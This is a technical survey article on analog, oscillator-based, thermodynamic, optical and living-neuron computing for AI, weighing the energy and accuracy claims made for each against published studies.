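The rule holds when thermal noise sets the limit. At room temperature, the minimum energy for 8 bits is about 0.0003 picojoules, far below the 1 picojoule that an H100 uses for a multiply-accumulate. Real converters use much more than this minimum, and at low precision their energy use usually rises more slowly than fourfold per bit. Büchel and colleagues say that the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with precision.

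A column's sum needs more bits than the inputs and weights that produce it. With 64 rows, 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the sum can reach 14,400, which takes 14 bits to record exactly. An 8-bit ADC discards the last six bits. Keeping those bits would take up to 4,096 times as much energy if thermal noise were the limit.

Designers can reduce the converters' share of the energy by building larger arrays, because an N-by-N array does N² multiplications but needs N conversions at its input and N at its output. However, long wires have resistance, so the farthest cells receive less voltage than they should. For this reason, *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) keeps its arrays to 64 by 64. At that size, each ADC reading covers only 64 multiplications, and a large matrix needs thousands of arrays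 and a digital circuit to add their partial sums.

Another approach is to split an 8-bit weight into two 4-bit halves, store them in separate cells, and combine the results digitally. This doubles the number of cells and readings, which takes far fewer resources than a 256-fold increase. But an error in reading the upper half counts 16 times as much as one in the lower half, so the circuit must read each half accurately enough to round it to the right value.

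### Five kinds of memory

| Memory | What stores the weight | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | The mix of crystal and glass in a small piece of material | Keeps its value without power; up to 16 levels per cell | Conductance drifts |
| Resistive (ReRAM) | A conducting path through an insulating layer | Dense and relatively easy to manufacture | About 4 bits per cell; uneven response to pulses |
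| Flash | Charge trapped in a transistor | Mature technology | Slow to rewrite, and wears out |
| Capacitor | Usually ordinary digital memory, with capacitors doing the arithmetic | Accurate, because capacitance depends on geometry | Takes more space per weight |
| Gain cell | Charge on a capacitor, read through a transistor | Fast to write, with little wear | Charge leaks away |

The 4-bit figure for resistive memory comes from *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which surveys what manufacturers can achieve in practice.

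Phase-change memory, resistive memory and flash suit a finished model, whose weights stay the same. The array holds the weights for months and never has to fetch them, provided the whole model fits, which is difficult for large models. TetraMem, a resistive-memory company, has just sent a new chip design to be manufactured. The chip holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, according to Peddie (2026) in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. NorthPole holds about six times as many, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 would need more than 1,000 of TetraMem's chips. Büchel and colleagues propose stacking memory in three dimensions as the solution. They cite an estimate that stacked analog memory could be up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than GPUs for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

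### Language models with noisy weights

When Büchel and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had confirmed on real analog chips that small networks, with fewer than 50 million weights, could tolerate the noise, but it was uncertain whether language models could. The IBM team tested two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and found that the standard versions did not tolerate the noise well.

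They then adapted the models by having each original generate 20 billion tokens of text and training a copy to reproduce the original's predictions on that text. During training, they added random errors to the copy's weights, rounded each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits, and repeatedly clipped the largest weights. Clipping helped more than the added noise did. A cell has a fixed range of conductances, so a few very large weights in an array force the rest into the low end of the range, where noise is large relative to the signal.

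The table shows average scores on nine tests, and separately on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, math | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, analog noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Adapted, analog noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| Digital baseline: 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 65.7 | 69.9 | 40.2 | 27.0 |
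| Adapted, rounded to 4-bit weights | 66.6 | 71.3 | 41.9 | 32.2 |

The adapted models recovered about half of the performance lost to noise and slightly outscored the digital baseline. A better 4-bit digital method still beat them by 1.3 to 1.5 points on average, but it rescales the activations for every token, which is inefficient on analog hardware.

These scores all come from simulations on GPUs, and no analog chip ran the models. The noise model is based on a real 64-core phase-change chip. The simulation also kept attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens, in 16-bit digital arithmetic.

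The bottom row matters most for judging analog hardware. Analog noise reduces accuracy about as much as rounding the weights to 4 bits does, so the fair comparison for an analog chip is a digital chip that uses 4-bit weights, such as NorthPole.

Averages also don't show how much the results vary. The team repeated each test with ten random sets of errors, which is like programming the same model onto ten chips. The original Phi-3-mini's math score had a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 1 point for the adapted version. Noise affected safety behavior too. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise but only 73% with it, while the adapted version still refused 81%. The original Llama model showed no such drop, so this may not be a general effect.

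Measurements on real hardware are less encouraging. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), Feng, Ye and colleagues used a cluster of 16 flash chips to do the matrix multiplications for models with 8 billion weights, while digital processors did everything else. Earlier analog studies of language models had used 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). With the flash chips, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The chips' effective error was about 15% of each weight, and Feng and colleagues provisionally estimated that Llama could tolerate only about 3% before losing 2% of its performance. They did not use noise-aware training like IBM's, which would probably have helped.

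Feng and colleagues propose changing the kind of model instead. Llama can't change a token once it has written it, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. One such model, LLaDA-8B, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% on the same chips. The repeated rounds didn't seem to be averaging out the noise, because drawing new errors for each round didn't help. The timing of decisions mattered more. When the researchers made a small diffusion model commit to a token at the start, the rest of the text differed from the reference in 84% of positions, compared with 27% when they waited eight rounds.

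But extra rounds use more energy. With 64 rounds, LLaDA used 0.41 joules per answer and lost 40% of its accuracy to noise. With 512 rounds, it lost only 4% but used 3.15 joules, nearly eight times as much. Some of the energy the analog array saves therefore goes into compensating for its errors.

### Attention with leaky capacitors

Attention needs a different memory. For every new token, the model computes a "key" and a "value" and adds them to the key-value cache. It then compares a "query" with all the stored keys and uses the scores to combine the stored values. Phase-change, resistive and flash cells are too slow to rewrite this often and would wear out. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that noise in the cache badly damages predictions, and that protecting part of the cache reduced average perplexity (a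 measure of uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) from 33.9 to 11.9.

Leroux and colleagues designed attention hardware around gain cells instead. One array holds the keys and another the values. The circuit encodes the query as voltage pulses with 16 possible lengths, and each stored number has only 8 levels. The first array's currents charge a set of capacitors, and each capacitor then emits a pulse whose length depends on its charge. These pulses go directly into the second array, so the signal stays analog through both multiplications without an ADC between them, which would use a lot of power. Simple counters measure the final pulses to a precision of 32 levels.

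The design would take 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules to process one token in one attention head (a large model has many heads working in parallel). Although it has hardly any conventional converters, digital control and routing would still use most of that energy, about 4 nanojoules, while the two arrays and their pulse circuits would use 1.8.

In the headline comparison, the analog design uses 70,000 times less energy than an H100 for the same attention step. At the 187 picojoules per number given earlier, reading the keys and values for 1,024 tokens from the H100's off-chip memory should take about 25 microjoules per head, roughly 4,000 times the analog design's energy. The rest of the gap is probably because a GPU is inefficient at running one small model for one user.

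These energy and speed figures come from circuit simulations, because the team has not built the chip. The accuracy results are simulated too. An adapted version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on standard language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. The adapted 1.5-billion-weight version scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for the original, but an ordinary model that the team trained for the same time scored 50.2%.

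Leakage could be a bigger problem than accuracy. The simulated silicon cell loses about 63% of its charge in 5 milliseconds. Leroux and colleagues assumed that each of GPT-2's 12 layers takes 65 nanoseconds, the time for attention alone, so a new token would arrive every 0.8 microseconds. NorthPole, which is very fast by current standards, takes about a millisecond per token. At NorthPole's speed, the stored keys and values would fade within about five tokens. Gain cells made with oxide semiconductors can hold their charge around a thousand times longer, which would probably solve the problem for short texts.

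Size is another constraint. The design keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens in each layer. Holding the 43-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama would take about 21,500 square millimeters at the estimated 1 square micrometer per cell, around 26 times the area of an H100's processor. Stacking the cells or compressing the cache would reduce the area needed.

### A chip that makes use of drift

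In July 2026 a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) in Science. Unlike the gain-cell design, the team's chip has been built. It reconstructs the folded surface of a patient's brain from MRI scans, which could help surgeons navigate during operations.

The method combines a small neural network with a solver for differential equations. The network calculates how each point on a smooth surface should move, and the solver moves the points in steps until the surface matches the brain. Because steps that are too large cause errors and overly small ones waste time, the solver keeps adjusting the step size, which takes many rounds of digital calculation on conventional hardware. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) explains that the Peking chip uses drift to set the step size instead.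 A phase-change cell's conductance represents the step size, and the chip times its pulses so that the conductance drifts to a suitable value by itself. Other cells store the network's weights and multiply in the usual analog way.

The memory arrays occupy 0.28 square millimeters, and one step of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds. The design is 3.8 to 36 times faster than other specialized chips for this kind of calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power.

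Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported that the chip was 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100. According to the paper's abstract, that range combines hardware measurements with simulations. The speedup also depends heavily on the accuracy required. Maier gives the GPU's time as 1.8 to 21 seconds, and the chip's as 426 milliseconds at the strictest error tolerance and 3.8 milliseconds at a very loose one. These times give a speedup of about 50 times at the strict setting and about 470 times at the loose one, so the 478-fold figure seems to describe a rough reconstruction and the 50-fold figure an accurate one.

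Even a 50-fold speedup is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how the chip would perform on large AI models. The network's biggest matrix is 128 by 128, about a thousandth the size of a single 4,096-by-4,096 layer in a language model, and work that small leaves most of a GPU idle. The title of Peking University's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), is also easy to misread. The chip completes a calculation step in under 10 milliseconds, roughly the timescale of neural activity, but it does not do as much computing as a brain.

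### Mythic and EnCharge

Two American companies, Mythic and EnCharge, show how far analog computing has come commercially. EnCharge, which grew out of a Princeton laboratory, uses capacitors. It announced its EN100 chip in May 2025 and has raised more than $144 million. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) found that, as of November 2026, the company had not yet published a price, a shipping date, sales figures or benchmarks, though it had filled one early-access program and announced another.

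The EN100 is rated at 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, cites 150 TOPS per watt for the matrix multiplication alone. If that applies to the EN100, the analog arithmetic uses about a sixth of the card's power. EnCharge claims up to 20 times better performance per watt than competitors, but it has not said what workload that claim is based on or at what precision it measured the 200 TOPS. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that found commercial digital accelerators had leveled off at around 10 TOPS per watt.

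The EN100 may not avoid the memory bottleneck either. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of separate memory with a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second. Peddie calculates that a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights can produce at most about 10 tokens per second if the weights have to come from that memory. The chip would then save energy on the multiplication but not on fetching the weights.

Mythic stores weights in flash cells, so it doesn't need to fetch the ones that fit on its chips. In *Mythic and Videantis*, an interview with Harold (2026), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says the analog part can only multiply matrices, which he calls 95% of the problem. Mythic has partnered with Videantis, which designs digital processors, to handle the rest. The interview raises the possibility of a 100-fold efficiency gain over GPUs. If the remaining 5% accounts for 5% of a GPU's energy,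 a digital part no more efficient than a GPU would limit the gain to 20-fold, even if the analog part used no energy. Reaching 100-fold would require a digital part at least five times as efficient as a GPU. On its website, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, Mythic advertises four products for markets including cars, robots, defense and business language models, and says the technology has real-world deployments.

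### Training on the array

All the language models above were trained on digital hardware. IBM's adaptation of Phi-3-mini alone took 96 GPUs about 230 hours, and Büchel and colleagues consider analog hardware "rather unsuitable for training." Inference only requires reading the cells, but training also requires changing them a great many times in tiny, accurate steps.

In principle an array can update its weights efficiently. Each weight should change in proportion to its input multiplied by the error at its output. The chip sends random pulses along each row, more often for larger inputs, and along each column, more often for larger errors. A cell changes only when pulses arrive on its row and column together. If pulses arrive half the time on a row and a fifth of the time on a column, they coincide a tenth of the time, which is the product of the two. Every cell updates at once, without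 any weight leaving the memory.

The cells respond unevenly to the pulses that adjust their weights. In many devices, a pulse that raises the weight has less effect as the weight nears its maximum, while a pulse that lowers it has more. For example, a cell might have a weight w between −1 and 1 and a basic step of 0.1, which is multiplied by (1 − w) for an upward pulse and (1 + w) for a downward one. Starting at 0.5, an upward pulse adds 0.05, raising the weight to 0.55. A downward pulse then subtracts 0.155, lowering it to 0.395. The two pulses should have canceled out, but they moved the weight by more than a full step. Training involves many such nearly canceling corrections, so the weights drift toward the point where the two responses are equal, whether or not that is a good value for the network. According to *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026), that point differs from device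 to device, so existing methods have to measure it for each one before training starts.

Coarse steps cause a separate problem: if the correction a weight needs is smaller than the cell's smallest step, the cell can only overshoot or stay where it is. Li and colleagues say that accurate training usually takes at least 8 bits, or 256 levels, per weight. Magnetic memory typically offers two levels per cell and resistive memory about 16. Electrochemical cells can offer thousands, but they are hard to manufacture with standard chip processes.

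The best-known remedy for uneven responses is Tiki-Taka, in which a second array accumulates the corrections and periodically passes them to the main one. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) proves that ordinary training on such devices leaves a permanent error and that Tiki-Taka can remove it. The proof does not cover cells with very few levels. For those cells, Li and colleagues add more arrays, each storing a finer correction to the ones before it, much as extra decimal places refine a number.

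They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, running part of a standard image network on simulated analog arrays. With four levels per cell, an improved version of Tiki-Taka reached 11% accuracy and the new method reached 70% using eight arrays. With 16 levels, Tiki-Taka reached 65% and the new method 72%. A hybrid method that calculates the corrections digitally did slightly better than the new method, with 70.3% at four levels and 73.2% at 16, but it needs much more digital memory and computation. The new method has not yet run on a real chip.

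Most experiments with real devices have not trained a whole network on them. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) built resistive-memory arrays for both training and inference and measured how the cells responded to pulses, then trained the networks in a simulation that used those measurements.

A Chinese company, Anatrix, is trying to speed up training in another way. Its AX100 chip represents a matrix equation as a circuit and reads the solution once the currents settle, which takes less than 100 nanoseconds. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that calculating weight updates this way cut the computation they required by 92% for one model and 56% for another. According to *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026), the models had 2.9 million and 2.7 million weights, about 25,000 times fewer than the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

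## Letting a physical system settle into the answer

Anatrix's chip reads its answer once the currents in a circuit stop changing. A more radical proposal is to build a whole AI model this way. Engineers set how strongly the parts of a circuit influence each other, start the circuit in a random state, let it run, and read off the result. The circuit computes by changing state, so no processor has to work through a list of multiplications.

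The best-known attempt is Un-0, an image generator released in June 2026 by Unconventional AI, a startup with $475 million in funding. So far Un-0 runs only as a simulation on ordinary digital hardware. It is evidence of what such a circuit could compute, but not of how much energy the circuit would use.

### Oscillators that pull on each other

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome or a loop of transistors that keeps switching itself on and off. Its phase θ is the angle it has reached in its cycle. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) uses the Kuramoto model, a standard description of oscillators that affect each other:

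dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Each oscillator i has a natural frequency ωᵢ, and every other oscillator j speeds it up or slows it down. The coupling strength Kᵢⱼ sets how strongly j affects i. A positive coupling draws their phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

With just two oscillators and the same coupling K in both directions, the gap φ between their phases follows

dφ/dt = Δω − 2K sin φ,

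where Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies. If Δω = 1 and K = 1, the gap stops changing when sin φ = 0.5, so one oscillator ends up a steady 30 degrees ahead of the other. If K is only 0.4, the pull can never make up for the difference in frequency, and the two drift past each other forever.

When all the natural frequencies are equal and every coupling is the same in both directions, the phases always move so as to lower a single quantity,

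E = −½ Σ Kᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ),

much as a ball rolls downhill. Training shapes the hills and valleys so that the low places correspond to useful answers. Un-0 only partly fits this picture. Its oscillators have different frequencies and some of its couplings work in one direction only, so it generally has no such quantity to minimize. It simply stops after a fixed time, whether or not the phases have settled.

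### From random phases to a picture

To make an image, Un-0 gives its main pool of oscillators random phases. A smaller group of oscillators, whose phases represent the requested category, shifts the pool's phases through one-way couplings. The pool's phases evolve together, and the program records them at a set time. A decoder, a small conventional neural network, turns the recorded phases into a color image. Different random starting phases give different images of the same category.

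Training adjusts the oscillators' couplings and natural frequencies. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) describes six models, with 1,024 to 16,384 simulated oscillators each. Unconventional AI trained them on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 categories, and a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million images.

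The usual score for such models is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network extracts features from generated and real images, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are, so a lower score is better. The table combines the company's scores, from Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, with scores on a variant called clean-FID, from the follow-up paper *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

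| Oscillators | Training images | FID | Clean-FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | CIFAR-10 | 11.01 | 11.16 |
| 2,048 | CIFAR-10 | – | 9.38 |
| 4,096 | CIFAR-10 | 8.76 | 8.86 |
| 6,656 | ImageNet | 8.41 | – |
| 16,384 | ImageNet | 6.74 | – |

Adding oscillators clearly helps. Live Science calls the results comparable to those of early digital generators such as Google's BigGAN, from 2018, and OpenAI's iDDPM, from 2021. But DDPM, a digital diffusion model from 2020, scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10 without using category labels. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* goes too far in describing Un-0 as comparable to Stable Diffusion, which makes much larger images from written descriptions. Unconventional AI itself says that conventional generators still produce better images with fewer parameters.

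Sun and colleagues tested how much the oscillators contribute beyond the decoder in their own model, which also has 4,096 oscillators and a decoder the same size as Un-0's. The full model averaged a clean-FID of 5.41. The score worsened to 10.14 when they removed the oscillators and gave the decoder random numbers plus a learned signal for the category, and to 10.02 when they kept the oscillators but left the couplings at random values. The oscillators therefore improved the score substantially only when their couplings were learned. The decoder with no oscillators came within 1.3 points of Un-0's 8.86, which raises some doubt about how much Un-0's oscillators contribute, although the two groups trained their models differently.

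### Connecting every oscillator to every other

Unconventional AI says Un-0 learns coupling strengths "between all pairs of oscillators," and the parameter counts support this. The 4,096-oscillator model has 19.43 million parameters, including 2.33 million in the decoder. The remaining 17.1 million are slightly more than the 16.8 million needed to give every pair of oscillators a separate coupling strength in each direction.

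With 16,384 oscillators, the same design has 134 million pairs and 268 million coupling strengths. That is only about 1/260 of the number of weights in Llama 3 70B, but on a chip each coupling needs its own physical circuit and wiring.

Oscillators are easy to make in large numbers. *Scientists synchronize 105,000 nano-oscillators in just 45 nanoseconds* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on one very large array, and Electronics For You's *Silicon Oscillators Reinvent AI Computing* describes a machine from the Korean institute KAIST that solves optimization problems with oscillators made from standard transistors. But Un-0 needs each pair of oscillators to have its own adjustable coupling, which is much harder to achieve than getting them to move in step.

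*Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), a Stanford paper co-written by Sara Achour, a co-founder of Unconventional AI, examines how much chip area those couplings take up. It compares two chips made with the same 65-nanometer process and the same area, 1.44 square millimeters. One holds 560 oscillators connected only to their neighbors, while the other holds just 30 because it connects every oscillator to every other.

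Thirty oscillators form 435 pairs. At the same area per pair, 134 million pairs would take up about 0.44 square meters, roughly 550 times the area of an H100's processor. A modern manufacturing process would shrink this considerably, but the number of pairs would still roughly quadruple each time the number of oscillators doubled. Wang calls all-to-all connections "physically prohibitive at scale."

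The alternative is to connect each oscillator only to those nearby. Wang simulated a 56-by-56 grid with 24 couplings per oscillator, plus a signal that pushes each oscillator toward one of two phases. Some oscillators represent pixels, and hidden ones around them help with the computation. The training loss depends only on the final image, because the physics is too inflexible to follow a prescribed path from noise to picture. Switching the couplings between four sets of values during a run improved the FID on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale handwritten digits, from 62.7 to 27.6. Removing the hidden oscillators worsened it to 43.0.

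This design is much easier to build than Un-0, but it has generated only digits and small pictures of clothing. Sun and colleagues' models also connect every unit to every other, and they list sparser connections as a question they have yet to explore.

Sun and colleagues do fix another problem, which is that Un-0 has different one-way couplings for each category, so a chip would have to rewrite them whenever a user switched categories. They instead keep all the couplings fixed and add one adjustable signal per oscillator. Making the couplings the same in both directions halves the number of strengths to store, and their best 4,096-oscillator model of this kind reached a clean-FID of 5.37.

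It also tolerated imprecise hardware in simulation. Storing the couplings with 5 bits and adding 5% random error did not worsen the score. The flash chips that ran Llama had a larger effective error, about 15%.

### Where the thousandfold saving comes from

The 1,000-fold figure is a goal, stated as "1000x efficiency in 5 years" in Krishnamoorthy's company slides, *The next substrate for intelligence*. Krishnamoorthy cites biology as proof that such efficiency is possible, and argues that a digital chip uses energy to force transistors into exact 0s and 1s and to move numbers around, while a circuit of oscillators would get the same result from currents that flow anyway.

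The brain's low energy use per synaptic event makes a 1,000-fold energy saving conceivable, at least compared with a GPU serving one user. But it doesn't show that a network of oscillators would be as efficient as a brain.

Unconventional AI also says Un-0 "validates" that AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware. A simulation can't validate that. In fact, the simulation depends on the very arithmetic the chip is meant to avoid. Because

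Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) = cos θᵢ · Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin θⱼ − sin θᵢ · Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ cos θⱼ,

each small step in time amounts to two multiplications of a matrix by a vector. For the largest Un-0, that would be more than 500 million multiply-accumulates per step.

Wang offers a more concrete estimate, based on the measured power of an existing 28-nanometer oscillator chip. An oscillator with 24 couplings would draw about 0.72 milliwatts, so the full grid of 3,136 would draw 2.3 watts. If an image took 10 microseconds, it would use 23 microjoules. Wang puts digital generators at 7 to 79 millijoules per image and describes the energy reduction as two orders of magnitude, but those figures imply a 300- to 3,400-fold reduction. With all-to-all connections, the same grid would use about 2.5 millijoules per image, a reduction of only 3- to 30-fold.

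Sun and colleagues project much lower energy use. They extrapolated from simulated circuits with 64 and 128 oscillators to get 84 nanojoules per image for 4,096 fully connected oscillators, not counting the decoder. Wang's formula gives 4.2 millijoules for the same number, 50,000 times as much. The gap comes partly from run time, since Sun and colleagues' simulated circuits finish in under 0.2 microseconds, and otherwise from the power each coupling draws. With estimates this far apart, the energy use of a large oscillator chip will remain highly uncertain until someone builds one.

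The decoder also limits the energy saving. For a similar model that uses voltages instead of oscillators, Sun and colleagues project that the physical system would use 0.11 microjoules per image, out of a total of 5.9 microjoules, even with the decoder on an efficient analog in-memory chip. The decoder would account for about 98% of the energy, so cutting the physical system's use to zero would hardly change the total. With the decoder on a GPU, the total would rise to the millijoule range.

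The same problem affects claims about single operations. One oscillator device replaces a single layer of an image-recognition network. AIP quotes Seyedeh Atiyeh Abbasi Jalal, who helped develop it, as saying that it uses about a million times less energy per operation than a GPU. If that layer accounted for half of the network's energy use, replacing it could at most halve the total.

These savings would apply to running a model, not to training it. Sun and colleagues train their model on conventional hardware, and Wang's method works backward through a digital simulation of the oscillators. The Next Web reported that, as of June 2026, Unconventional AI had no chip and no timeline for commercial hardware, though it planned to release schematics soon.

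### Machines that use noise or light

Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that most circuits have to suppress. The noise keeps moving the system between states, and the system spends more time in low-energy states than in high-energy ones. If engineers set the energies correctly, each reading is a random sample from the probability distribution they want. This is useful because image generators and language models both work by sampling.

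The same effect can invert a matrix. In a circuit whose energy is ½xᵀAx, where x is the list of voltages and A is a matrix set by the couplings, the covariance matrix of the voltages is proportional to the inverse of A. In 2025, the startup Normal Computing reported inverting matrices this way on a circuit board with eight coupled cells. That confirms the principle, but any laptop can invert such a small matrix almost instantly.

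Another design generates images using a grid of circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on their neighbors. A chain of these grids removes noise from an image in stages. When Wang reran this model in software with about as many parameters as the oscillator grid, it scored 107.8 on MNIST, compared with the oscillators' 27.6.

Optical machines represent numbers as the brightness or phase of light. Beams can cross without disturbing each other, so lenses and filters can make many connections without the wires that limit oscillator chips. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team described a working example in which light does the multiplying and adding while analog electronics feed the result back in until it stops changing. The team used it to classify images and solve optimization problems.

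*Photonics Takes the Energy Out of AI*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that a UCLA system produces a new image in a single optical snapshot, where a digital diffusion model needs hundreds or thousands of steps, and performs comparably to digital generators. Some of that advantage comes from needing only one step, which is also true of some digital generators.

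## Computing with living human neurons

Living-neuron computers also use a physical system to do the calculation, but that system is tissue, which keeps changing its own connections in response to activity. In several controlled experiments, neurons in a dish have improved at very simple tasks within minutes. Where researchers checked whether the improvement lasted, most of it had gone within an hour or by the next session. In most of the experiments, a conventional program did part of the learning.

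### From a skin sample to a culture

Researchers grow the neurons from a small sample of skin or blood, not from brain tissue. They turn some of the sample's cells into stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell, and then use chemical signals to guide the stem cells to become neurons. They can grow either a flat culture or an organoid this way.

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for flat cultures. The team, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, grows young cortical and hippocampal neurons for 30 to 40 days and freezes them. It then coats a chip so that cells will stick to it and adds 200,000 thawed neurons, sometimes on top of a layer of astrocytes, which support neurons in the brain. After a week, a drug stops any remaining cells from dividing. The chip stays at body temperature,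 and staff replace half the nutrient fluid three times a week. The neurons need another 60 days to connect and mature, so a usable culture takes about three months.

An organoid grows as a ball of cells instead of a flat layer. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids* describes a guided method that first blocks two signaling pathways to turn stem cells into precursors of nervous tissue. One set of growth factors keeps the precursors multiplying, and another helps them mature. The resulting ball contains excitatory and inhibitory neurons, support cells and leftover precursors. It resembles a piece of developing brain more closely than a flat culture does, but it is harder to keep alive and to reach with electrodes.

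### Sending in a task and reading out an answer

When a neuron fires, it slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around it. An electrode under the culture detects this change, and software counts a spike whenever the voltage rises far enough above the background noise. Electrodes can also deliver small pulses that make nearby neurons fire.

Zhou and colleagues write one round of computing as

y = d(b(e(x))).

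Here x is the information about the task, e is the encoder that turns it into pulses, b is the culture's response, d is the decoder that turns spikes into an action, and y is that action. Feedback then changes b, so the culture may respond differently next time. If the encoder and decoder stay fixed in an experiment, any improvement has to come from the tissue, but if they learn too, the improvement might come from them.

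In the team's own test, a simulated creature searches a six-by-six grid for food. A sensor detects whether the smell is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. With one of the settings that worked well, the encoder sends 4, 22 or 40 pulses per second for these readings, always to the same electrodes in the center of the chip. The decoder counts spikes in three outer regions, which stand for turning left, moving forward and turning right. It picks the region whose activity has risen most above its normal level. The software then sends five regular bursts of pulses if the move was helpful, or random pulses if it wasn't.

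Cortical Labs uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle to explain how random pulses could teach neurons. The principle holds that neural systems act to make their inputs predictable, so regular pulses work as a reward and random ones as a punishment. A simpler explanation, which also fits the experiments so far, is that regular bursts strengthen whichever connections were just active, while random pulses disrupt them.

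*Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review, describes other ways to decode a culture's activity. In some robots, wheel speed rises in proportion to the culture's firing rate, while other systems use machine learning to interpret the spikes. A machine-learned decoder can extract more information from the tissue, but it makes the tissue's own contribution harder to measure.

### Pong

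Researchers had connected cultured neurons to machines before Cortical Labs began. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, from 2008, describes a loop between a cultured network and a robot or simulated animal. Cortical Labs' DishBrain system became far better known because it used a familiar video game. Its experimental controls were also fairly thorough.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew mouse or human neurons on a chip and connected them to a simplified version of Pong. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of eight electrodes stimulated the neurons, and the rate rose from 4 to 40 pulses per second as the ball approached. Spikes in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and spikes in another moved it down. The neurons received regular pulses for a tenth of a second after a hit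 and random pulses for four seconds after a miss. After a miss, the ball then set off in a random direction.

The team ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes, 239 of them with neurons playing normally. In the rest, the paddle's movements came from chips containing only fluid, from neurons that received no information about the ball, or from computer-generated noise. Only the neurons playing normally had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control group. The human neurons started out worse than the fluid-only chips, so part of their improvement was catching up.

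A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Neurons improved over time when they received the usual regular and random pulses. They did not improve significantly when silence replaced the feedback, or when the ball kept bouncing after a miss.

DishBrain is strong evidence that the tissue itself adapted, because the decoding software did not learn and only adjusted for differences in how active the two sets of regions were. The fluid-only controls are also important, because a stimulation pulse can leak into the recording and look like neural activity. Kagan and colleagues found in pilot tests that their first method of screening out such pulses was unreliable, and they replaced it before the main experiment.

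The cultures played poorly, however, and a rally of more than three hits counted as long. The learning was also short-lived, since cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. They didn't tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half. The word "sentience" in the title caused much of the publicity, but the paper uses it narrowly, to mean "responsive to sensory impressions."

### Three experiments with organoids

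Brainoware, from Feng Guo's group at Indiana University Bloomington, used an organoid as a reservoir. In reservoir computing, a complicated system turns each input into a rich pattern of activity, and engineers train only a simple decoder to interpret the pattern. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023), Cai, Guo and colleagues converted 240 recordings of eight men saying Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses. The decoder had to identify the speaker from the organoid's response.

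Accuracy at telling eight voices apart rose from about 51% to about 78% over two days of training, which is still a modest score. Guessing would have scored 12.5%, so the decoder could already do much of the task using an untrained organoid. The 27-point gain seems to reflect changes in the tissue, because it disappeared when the team used a drug to block the strengthening and weakening of synapses. Those changes probably lasted at least hours, since they built up over two days.

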